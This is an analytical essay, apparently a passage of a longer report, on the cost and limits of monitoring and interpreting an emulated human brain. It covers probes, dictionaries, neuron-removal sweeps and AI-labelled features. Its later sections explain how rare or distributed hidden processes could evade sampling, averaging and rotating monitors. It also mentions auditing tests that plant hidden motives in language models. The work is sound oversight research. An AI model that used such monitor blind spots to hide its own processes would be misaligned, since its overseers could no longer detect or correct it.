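For a brain emulation, the count of small dimensions is probably the more important result. Sixteen numbers per moment would be a very compact record of a million neurons and might be enough to tell whether a mouse was running, but they would leave out half of the variance. Someone who wanted to know what an emulated person was remembering could not assume that the answer lay in the half that was kept. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a similar spread in people looking at natural scenes, with variance distributed over nearly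 four orders of magnitude of dimensions. The small patterns can also carry usable information. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) analysed mouse visual cortex and found that noise shared between neurons does not limit how much information about what the animal sees can be gained by including more neurons.

### Simple tasks make activity look simple

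Laboratory tasks may also have made brains look more compressible than they are. Suppose a monkey repeatedly reaches for one of eight targets. Each reach takes 600 milliseconds, and the activity changes noticeably only every 100 milliseconds. Averaged over many repetitions, the recording has about six distinct moments for each target, so it cannot have more than about 48 dimensions, whether it covers a hundred neurons or a million. Because the task sets this limit, researchers cannot tell from the recording how many dimensions the brain could use.

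Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, says researchers should probably expect low dimensionality from such constrained experiments. Activity in the motor cortex has more dimensions when animals make a wide range of movements than when they only reach from point to point. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality in rats' taste-related cortex grew faster with the number of neurons while the animals waited between trials than while they responded to a stimulus. An emulated person going about an ordinary day would presumably produce much more varied activity than animals in these experiments.

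The true complexity could also be lower than these counts suggest, because principal component analysis finds only straight directions, and activity can lie on a curved surface. Perich compares this to a sheet of paper folded into a crane, which takes up three dimensions although the sheet has only two. The activity of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat explores, takes up about six dimensions by principal component analysis, but it lies on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut.

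The difference can be very large. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a model with 50 underlying variables in which the measured dimensionality kept growing, almost without limit, as the number of neurons rose to 10,000, because the neurons responded to those variables in nonlinear ways. So the growth that Manley and colleagues found doesn't prove that the cortex has an unlimited number of independent variables. But the model doesn't show that the mouse cortex has only 50, and an analyst would have to find the right curved surface before using it to compress the data.

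None of these estimates would apply directly to a full emulation trace, because calcium imaging blurs the timing of spikes and an emulation's trace could also include every synapse.

### Predicting the activity of a zebrafish brain

Trying to predict what comes next in a recording is another way to find out how much structure it contains. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this kind for an entire vertebrate brain. It uses a recording of a six-day-old zebrafish larva, whose brain is small and transparent enough to film at the level of single cells. The larva's head was fixed but its tail was free. For about two hours it responded to nine kinds of moving or changing images while a microscope scanned its whole brain every 0.914 seconds.

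The film has 1.5 trillion voxels. The team corrected for the slow deformation of the brain, then trained software to find neurons, using about 2,000 examples marked by hand. The software found 71,721 probable neurons. Keeping one number per neuron per frame reduced the data about 2,700-fold.

A competing model receives either 4 or 256 frames and predicts the next 32, about half a minute of activity. Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and measured brightness. The team reserved part of the recording for testing, including one kind of image that was not used in training.

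Most models beat simple guesses, such as repeating each neuron's recent average. The best overall was a video model with 18 million parameters that used the three-dimensional film instead of the extracted traces. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models trained on traces made too little use of other neurons' activity.

AI systems have since written models that are more accurate or need less computing. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly writes and revises code. Its model beat all the earlier ones, including the video model, except at predicting a single frame ahead. In February 2026, *Aster* reported a model that matched the best human-made model's error of 0.0182 on that remaining task, in the version with 4 frames of context, with 190 times less computing. The human-made model had trained for 36 hours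 on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, so the new one needed about three GPU-hours. The AI system, also called Aster, took about two and a half days to find the new model.

Computing costs this low hardly limit research on a brain of this size. A good score is harder to interpret. The test covers only one fish for two hours, and it predicts frames 0.9 seconds apart, an interval in which an emulation with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds would take about 9,000 steps. A successful black-box model also predicts the activity without explaining it, which leaves researchers with a second network to interpret.

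The same fish should eventually allow a better test, because researchers could ask whether knowing its wiring improves predictions. After the recording, the team imaged its brain with an electron microscope, and specialists have been correcting the software's map of its neurons and synapses. Janelia, an American research institute, describes a zebrafish map of about 140,000 neurons, with matching activity data, that will have taken about 35 person-years of work. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* reports an early attempt to build some biology into a model. That model adjusted each neuron's biophysical properties according to its recent activity. It did about as well as the models trained on traces, but not as well as the video model.

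### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The first complete wiring diagram dates from 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a 340-page description of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with the page heading "The Mind of a Worm". They had cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced about 300 neurons by hand, combining material from several animals.

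According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on this wiring now reproduce specific behaviours, but a validated emulation of the worm was still a goal in 2025. The wiring diagram does not include enough information to build one, because electron microscope images show which neurons touch but little about the transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine what a connection does.

Recording the neurons does not fully solve this problem. Suppose neuron C fires whenever A and B fire, and A and B always fire together. The recording fits equally well if A alone drives C, if B alone does, or if each contributes half. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, but stimulating A on its own would. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore argue for experiments that switch individual neurons on or off, usually with light, while recording the others. Researchers have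 proposed doing this systematically for the whole worm.

The builders of a human emulation would face this difficulty when setting its constants. Once it was running, they could rerun the same moment with and without a particular neuron, which no one can do with an animal. But even a worm-sized network of 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs and 4.5 million triples that could be switched off, so researchers would need some idea of what to test.

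Activity in the worm may be simpler than its wiring. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that existing recordings support roughly 30 well-measured dimensions of activity. The estimate rises with the number of neurons recorded, so it may be too low.

### A fruit fly's brain run as a simple model

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring can be enough to predict something useful. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model built from a map of an adult fly's brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The model uses integrate-and-fire neurons and bases the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. Other software had predicted each neuron's transmitter from the brain images, and so whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

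The model has only one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. The team set it using a known feeding circuit. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team chose the value at which strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

To test the model, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of those made flies extend the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also made flies extend it.

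| | Proboscis extended | No extension |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

These results give an accuracy of 95%, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because most types don't affect the proboscis. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that did affect it, with only one false alarm. The result depended on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run when the strengths were correct.

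The model also correctly predicted how tastes interact and which circuit flies use to groom their antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of its 164 predictions across all tests were correct.

The model missed the effect of Phantom, a cell type that inhibits other neurons. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. In a living fly, Phantom may inhibit a neuron that is already suppressing the feeding circuit. The model also missed the effect of a cell type called Usnea. When the team blocked a gene in those cells that is needed to make neuropeptides, the flies responded as if Usnea had been silenced, so its effect probably depends on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

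These successes are limited evidence about a whole brain. The team chose circuits with known inputs and outputs and only a few steps between them. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The model has no learning or ongoing activity, so it cannot be used to test whether wiring alone is enough to recover a memory or a mood.

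Two other fly models in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues used different evidence. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the visual system and trained it to detect motion. It developed several response patterns that biologists had already measured in flies. Cowley and colleagues trained a model mostly on behaviour. They silenced 23 types of visual neuron in turn, filmed the courtship of 459 pairs of flies and trained the model to predict how each loss changed the male's behaviour. Its internal units matched real neural responses with a correlation of 35%, although it was not trained on any neural recordings. Experiments that change the brain can therefore reveal something about its neurons without a complete map or recording.

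### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

When a method finds a pattern in a brain, researchers have no known right answer to check it against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscience's standard methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and early games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and built a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to run the original games.

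Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the start of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, roughly twice the fuller activity trace of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They could read every transistor without noise and remove any one of them. They reasoned that a good analysis should lead towards the account in an engineering textbook, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, moves numbers between small stores called registers and performs arithmetic on them, using circuits made of simple logic gates.

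They first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. A transistor that only one game needed during the test performs a basic operation, such as part of an addition, but a researcher might have mistaken it for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

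Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular image. They found several strong matches, but none had a direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They also used a statistical method to find which regions influence which others. It got some connections right but missed others, including an obvious one between two kinds of register.

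Dimensionality reduction did somewhat better. It condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip follows a list of instructions.

Jonas and Kording conclude that current methods might fail to explain a brain however much data was available. They accept that a brain is very different from a chip and does far more in parallel, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on it. They concede that they used classic methods in a routine way, and that some newer ones might do better. They also concede that they studied the chip only during the first moments of three complicated games. If they had made it repeat one kind of calculation, removing transistors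 might have revealed which ones were needed for that calculation.

This last objection considerably weakens the pessimistic conclusion. The study shows that complete data and standard statistics were not enough, but it did not test what an investigator could learn by designing new programs for the chip and revising a theory after each result. Shiu and colleagues worked more like that, starting from a known behaviour and testing each prediction on living flies. They were also guided by decades of research on how flies feed.

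Their experience supports Jonas and Kording's main recommendation, to try methods on systems with known answers before trusting them on a brain. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) does this with a simulated zebrafish. A brain emulation would allow the same complete access as the chip, and its operators could choose what the emulated person saw and heard. But they would have no textbook to check their conclusions against, and they could not make a brain perform one basic operation at a time.

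## Projected cost of analysing an emulated brain

Nobody has analysed a brain emulation, so any cost estimate has to start from methods that researchers have used on language models and recorded brains. The projections below apply those methods to 86 billion neurons. Figures without a cited source are new calculations, and many would change tenfold if a single assumption changed.

The emulation runs at the speed of a living brain on 20,000 H100 chips, performs 10^19 FLOP per second and costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If moving data made it 300 times slower, each hour of brain activity would cost 300 times as much to emulate. Its neurons average one spike per second. The analysis takes ten readings a second from every neuron, each counting the spikes since the last reading. Each analysis chip costs $2 an hour and performs 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Hard drives cost $19 per terabyte.

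### Probes

A probe needs one weight for each neuron it reads. A probe of the whole brain would need 86 billion weights, or 172 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, which would fit on three H100s. Each reading takes about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP, so at ten readings a second the probe would use less than one five-millionth of the computing that the emulation uses. Reading every millisecond, to catch information in the exact timing of spikes, would take a hundred times more computing, which is still negligible.

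Fitting the weights is also cheap. Ten thousand examples, each with one spike count per neuron, take up 860 terabytes, which would fit on $16,000 of hard drives. The fitting method uses only the similarity between each pair of examples, and calculating those 50 million similarities would take about five H100-hours.

Labelled examples are the harder part. For a language model, a researcher can collect deceptive texts by any author and run thousands of them at once. An emulated person would have to live through each situation and have some reason to deceive. At ten simulated seconds per example, 10,000 examples take 28 hours and cost $560,000 to $2.2 million. The operators could restart from the same saved state each time so that the person didn't remember earlier examples, but the person would then begin every example in the same mood and with the same recent memories. They would also have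 to repeat the work for each new person, because the neurons in two brains don't match up one to one.

A probe with 86 billion weights, fitted to 10,000 examples, can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researchers would therefore have to test the probe on held-out examples, and probably limit it to fewer neurons.

### Correlations and shared patterns

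A full table of the correlations between neurons takes

(8.6 × 10^10)² × 8 bytes = 5.9 × 10^22 bytes

or 59 zettabytes, nearly four times the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. The drives would cost $1.1 trillion. Dropping the redundant half and using 4-byte numbers reduces the table to 15 zettabytes and the drives to $280 billion.

Computing the correlations costs much less than storing them. An hour of activity gives 36,000 readings per neuron, and correlating every pair takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or about $300 million of chip time. A program could therefore work through the pairs in batches and keep only the strong correlations. But with 3.7 × 10^21 pairs, some unrelated neurons would have correlations of 0.05 or more by chance, and a search through all pairs could not distinguish weaker real correlations from these chance ones.

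Researchers could also keep only the correlations between neurons that share a synapse. A table of these would have at most 10^14 to 10^15 entries and fit on drives costing $8,000 to $76,000. It would leave out pairs of neurons that act together only through other neurons.

A program can find the main shared patterns without a table. It starts by giving every neuron a random weight and adding up the weighted activity at each reading. It then resets each neuron's weight according to how closely that neuron's activity followed the total, and repeats the process until the weights settle on the strongest pattern. Each round handles every spike twice, so the work grows with the number of spikes, not the number of pairs. Finding 1,000 patterns in a simulated day, with 100 rounds for each, would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or $3,300 of chip time. Irregular memory access could easily raise the cost a hundredfold,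 to $330,000, which would still be affordable.

### Dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder needs two grids of weights, an encoder and a decoder. Barez and colleagues explain that older dictionary methods have no encoder and must search for the best combination of features for every list of activations, which is too slow for modern language models. The encoder avoids this search but doubles the number of weights.

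One dictionary for the whole brain would be enormous, so suppose that researchers divide the N neurons into blocks of B neurons and train a separate dictionary for each. If a dictionary has E features per neuron (its expansion), then it has E × B features, and each of its two grids has E × B × B weights. With N/B blocks,

total weights = (N/B) × 2 × E × B² = 2 × E × N × B

For eightfold expansion and blocks of 10,000 neurons,

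2 × 8 × 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 weights

That is 14 to 140 times the number of synapses in the brain. Treating the brain as a single block would take 1.2 × 10^23 weights.

The same expansion on every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives

2 × 8 × 7,168² × 61 ≈ 5 × 10^10 weights

or 3% of the model's parameters. The dictionaries themselves are about equally dense in the two cases, with 160,000 weights for each neuron and 115,000 for each activation. The systems they describe are not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3.7 million parameters for each activation that the dictionaries read, while the brain has only 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

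An eightfold expansion is also modest. A million-feature dictionary for one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have 140 features per activation. At that ratio, the dictionaries for the brain would need 2.4 × 10^17 weights.

Training on 100 million readings would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $9 million. Running the emulation for the 116 days needed to produce those readings would cost $56 million to $220 million. Goodfire used 3 billion tokens to train its dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. Collecting 3 billion readings from a single emulation would take nine and a half years of the person's simulated life, but operators could collect them sooner by running several copies at once.

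Some of the features would probably be useless. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that up to 90% of the features in very wide dictionaries never become active unless the training includes countermeasures. In a 16-million-feature dictionary of GPT-4, countermeasures cut the share to 7%. Each block's dictionary would have only 80,000 features, so inactive features might be a smaller problem. All the blocks together would still have 690 billion features to interpret.

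### Removing each neuron in turn

To find out what each neuron does, researchers could remove it, run the emulation for one simulated second and compare the result with a normal run. At the 10^18 FLOP per second that Sandberg and Bostrom give for a spiking network, doing this for every neuron takes

8.6 × 10^10 runs × 10^18 FLOP ≈ 10^29 FLOP

With the 2025 estimate of 10^19 FLOP per second, it takes ten times as much.

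Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in the AI industry, estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any model it knows of. Newer models may have used more. The sweep through all the neurons would take about 170 times as much computing as training Grok 4, and roughly 9,000 times as much as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 33 trillion training tokens imply about 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, training runs would grow from the size of Grok 4's to the size of the sweep in a little over three years.

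Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At half their peak speed, those chips would need about three years for the sweep. They would probably need far longer in practice, because the largest brain simulations have used only 1% or 2% of their machines' arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecast that the data centre sites then under discussion could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a range that includes the compute needed for the sweep.

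Even a complete sweep would show only what each neuron did during one particular second. If two neurons do the same job, removing only one may change nothing, and testing every pair would take about 4 × 10^39 FLOP. In a chaotic network, removing almost any neuron would eventually change some spikes, so researchers would have to repeat the runs with different random seeds to identify changes larger than the emulation's ordinary variation.

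Removing neurons in blocks of 10,000 would take only 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. If removing a block had an interesting effect and a single neuron was responsible, repeatedly halving the block could identify that neuron in about 14 steps.

Calculating backwards from an outcome might take even less computing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer simulation software supports automatic differentiation, which developers use to train language models. One forward and one backward run, together needing perhaps three times the computing of an ordinary run, would estimate how a small change in each of the 86 billion neurons would affect one chosen output. But removing a neuron is not a small change, and in a chaotic network the estimates become useless after a short time. The method is therefore best for choosing which neurons to remove in a proper test.

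### The case that the tools could not cope

The 59-zettabyte table supports the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that analysing billions of neurons would take new algorithms. A method that needs less computation already exists for some questions, such as finding the main shared patterns, but not for others. Finding every weak link between two neurons, for example, still requires examining every pair.

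Dividing the brain into blocks makes dictionaries feasible but hides long-range interactions. Two neurons chosen at random have one chance in 8.6 million of being in the same block. A second layer of dictionaries could detect patterns across blocks. If each block passed on ten summary numbers, the second layer would need only about a thousandth as many weights as the first, but it would miss any pattern those numbers didn't capture.

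Analysing the features by hand would be impossible without automation. At five minutes each, 690 billion features would take 57 billion hours, or a year's work for 29 million people.

Some authors doubt that analysing an emulation would lead to understanding, even if people could do it. Jonas and Kording doubted that standard neuroscience methods would do so after trying them on a microprocessor, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people might build an emulation without understanding it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI systems, partly because researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models.

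That last argument seems only partly right to me. Researchers have far more practice with language models, but an emulation's operators would have the same complete access to its variables. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a working emulation to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. None of these authors estimated the cost of monitoring one.

### Two processes that might escape

Researchers could reduce the work by sampling or averaging the data, summarising them where they are produced, or recomputing only the periods of interest. Two hypothetical processes illustrate what each method might miss.

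The rare process involves 1,000 neurons in a single block, each of which fires ten extra spikes during one second a day. The distributed process involves one neuron in each of the 8.6 million blocks, and these neurons fire 10% faster for an hour a day. A probe with the right weights would detect the rare process at once and the distributed one within a few seconds. It is unclear whether anyone could find either process without knowing which neurons to read.

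#### Sampling

Reading one neuron in a thousand shrinks the correlation table a millionfold, to 15 petabytes in the compact format. If a process involves k neurons and the sample includes a fraction f of the brain, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − f)^k

For the rare process, this is 37%. Even when the sample includes one of the 1,000 neurons, ten extra spikes from that neuron would not look unusual.

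The sample would include about 8,600 neurons from the distributed process. An hour of data would be enough to detect a 10% rise in each neuron's firing rate if neurons fired at random around perfectly steady rates, but real rates are far less steady. For example, the granule cells that Powell and colleagues recorded fired almost sixty times faster when the mice began to walk.

Sampling in time has a similar weakness. A monitor that watched a random 1% of seconds would probably need more than two months to see the rare process even once.

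#### Averaging over cell types and regions

Researchers could divide the brain into 1,000 regions and 100 cell types, then average the activity within each of the 100,000 groups. The full correlation table would then take 80 gigabytes, the same as for a recording of 100,000 neurons.

Each group of about 860,000 neurons normally fires 860,000 spikes a second, and the rare process adds 10,000. That increase would stand out if the neurons fired independently, but if pairs of neurons have an average correlation of just 0.001, the total normally varies by about 27,000 spikes from one second to the next, which hides the process. Averaging over blocks of 10,000 neurons would work better, because the process would double its block's activity. The researchers would then have to distinguish the process from the many ordinary causes that might double a block's activity.

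No average of this kind would reveal the distributed process. It adds about nine spikes a second to each group of 860,000 neurons.

#### Searching for shared patterns

The distributed process might appear in a search for patterns across the whole brain. If all other activity were independent, a standard result in statistics says that principal component analysis can detect a pattern when

m × ρ > √(N/T)

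where m is the number of neurons involved, ρ the average correlation that the pattern creates between them, N the total number of neurons and T the number of readings. The distributed process creates a correlation of only about 0.00004, but it involves so many neurons that about 20 hours of readings would be enough. In a real brain, thousands of stronger patterns would come ahead of it on the list. Someone would have to look far enough down and recognise that this one mattered.

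The rare process involves too few neurons, too briefly, for this method, which is better suited to the distributed process. The block's own dictionary might learn a feature for the rare process, which would appear in about 1,200 of the 100 million training readings. The distributed process changes only one neuron in each block, so nothing in training would lead any block's dictionary to represent it.

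#### Summarising and recomputing

Each of the emulation's 20,000 chips could calculate its own neurons' contribution to 1,000 probes and send only the results. At ten readings a second, the chips would send a total of 0.8 gigabytes per second, about a thousandth of the rate needed to send the spike list. This would keep everything the probes need but discard all other data, so a researcher who later had a new question would have to rerun the emulation from a saved state.

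Recomputing can recover every variable, but only for periods that someone has chosen to examine. If a process never sets off an alarm, no one will choose to examine the period when it ran. Recomputing is therefore much more useful for explaining known events than for discovering unknown ones.

### Using AI systems to interpret the features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that people cannot interpret millions of features by hand, and offer free software that uses language models instead. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the cost of describing one feature as

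P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

where P_in and P_out are the prices of a token that the describing model reads or writes, and the T terms count the tokens in the instructions, the examples and the answer. The choice of model matters a great deal. Describing all the features in a set of dictionaries for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would cost $65 with a cheap model and $1,088 with a larger one.

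The price also depends on how much checking the work includes. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes an explanation, tests it on new examples and revises it. For each feature, the agent makes 13 calls to a language model and uses about 17,000 tokens, 34 times the cost of asking once for an explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 on explanations for 540 features and $45 on scoring those explanations.

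Filters can reduce the number of features to judge. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a dictionary for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. One filter kept only features that were stable across separately trained dictionaries. This cut the judging cost by 90% but found 9 interpretable features instead of the full search's 17. With a second filter, judging only 25 of the 141 features would have found 14 interpretable ones.

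| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 690 billion features |
|---|---|---|
| One question to a cheap model | $0.0002 | $120 million |
| Agent with a cheap model | $0.006 | $4 billion |
| Explanation and scoring, language-specific features | $0.09 | $64 billion |
| Agent with a leading model | Up to $0.13 | Up to $89 billion |
| Judging, Boltz-1 | $0.21 | $140 billion |
| Judging after the stability filter, Boltz-1 | $0.02 | $14 billion |

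These prices will fall. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, a cost of $64 billion would fall below $100 million in three years, so cost is a weak reason to think people could never label a brain's features.

Label quality is a more lasting concern. If an AI system labelled 95% of the features correctly, 34 billion labels would still be wrong. Brain features may also be harder to explain. An AI system can explain a language model's feature using the passages of text that activate it. For a brain feature, it would have to use a recording of what the emulated person was seeing, doing and saying. That recording may explain little about the feature, as was the case for most of the dimensions that Manley and colleagues found in mice.

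AI systems would be more useful if they chose what to investigate. An agent could follow a surprising probe reading to the neurons behind it, remove some of them in a copy of the emulation and revise its theory, labelling only what it needed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such experiments need far less data than passive recording to determine how neurons respond to their inputs. The agent would still need a starting point, and neither of the two invented processes would give it an obvious one.

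### What 1% of the computing would buy

Suppose the operators limit monitoring to 1% of the emulation's own computing, which is 10^17 FLOP per second. That would take 200 H100s, at $400 an hour. Those chips have 16 terabytes of memory in total, which is a tighter limit than their computing speed.

Running the encoders for every block ten times a second would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, slightly over the budget. Skipping the neurons that had not fired would reduce the computation about tenfold. But the encoder weights take up 14 petabytes at 2 bytes per weight, and holding them in fast memory would take 172,000 H100s, more than eight times as many as the emulation uses.

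One possible division of the 200 chips is:

| Use | Share of arithmetic | Share of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 40 probes that read every neuron | 0.07% | 43% |
| 100,000 probes that each read a million neurons | 0.002% | 4% |
| Averages for 100,000 groups, with all their correlations | Under 0.001% | Under 1% |
| Dictionaries for one block in 3,000 | 0.05% | 29% |
| A language model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 16 chips | 8% | 8% |

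This leaves more than 90% of the available arithmetic unused. If event-driven updates cut the emulation's computing thirtyfold and the budget shrank in proportion, everything except the language model would still fit.

This is ample for questions that researchers have already chosen. They could check continuously for thousands of known states, such as pain, drowsiness or recognition of a particular face, if they had enough labelled examples to train the probes. The language model could process up to 80,000 tokens a second, enough for the agent method to explain about 400,000 features a day. At that rate, explaining the 230 million features in the monitored blocks would take about a year and a half, and explaining those in the whole brain would take more than 4,000 years.

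The operators could keep all the encoder weights on $260,000 of hard drives and rotate through the blocks. If they watched each set of blocks for a minute, they would cover the whole brain every 50 hours. But the rare process runs for only one second a day, so they would wait about eight years on average before they were watching the right block when it ran.

Investigating false alarms could cost more than the monitoring itself. The 40 whole-brain probes would produce 35 million readings a day, so if one reading in a million were a false alarm, the operators would have 35 a day to investigate. If the emulation's state were saved every hour, each investigation would require rerunning half an hour of the emulation on average, and the reruns would add more than 70% to the cost of the emulation. To keep the added cost below 1%, fewer than one reading in 70 million could be a false alarm. Replaying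 only the neurons involved, from a stored list of spikes, would be much cheaper and would probably settle most cases.

### Answering a question and ruling everything out

If a monitor doesn't detect a process, that is some evidence that the process is absent, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the monitor was to detect the process if it were present. If researchers examine n randomly chosen seconds with a perfect detector and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the process occurs in fewer than about 3/n of all seconds. At that confidence, ruling out a process that occurs for one second a day takes about three days of data, and ruling out one that occurs for one second a year takes about three years of data.

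An imperfect detector needs proportionally longer. A rotating monitor that covers each block one three-thousandth of the time would need about 25 years to rule out the process that runs for one second a day in a given block, even if its dictionary always identified the process while the block was being monitored.

Researchers can measure the detection rate for a known process by setting it off deliberately, but they cannot do this for a process that nobody has thought of. The best substitute would be to have one team plant artificial processes in a copy of the emulation and another team try to find them, much as Anthropic trained a hidden motive into a language model to test its tools. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a similar check for the scanning stage, in which software would try to recover the wiring of artificial brain tissue whose wiring was already known.

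If the second team found 95 of 100 planted processes, that would be good evidence that it could find similar ones. It would be much weaker evidence that the team could find a process unlike any of the 100, and the most worrying process might be one that neither team had imagined. With more computing, the monitor could cover more neurons for longer, but the detection rate for unfamiliar processes would still be unknown.
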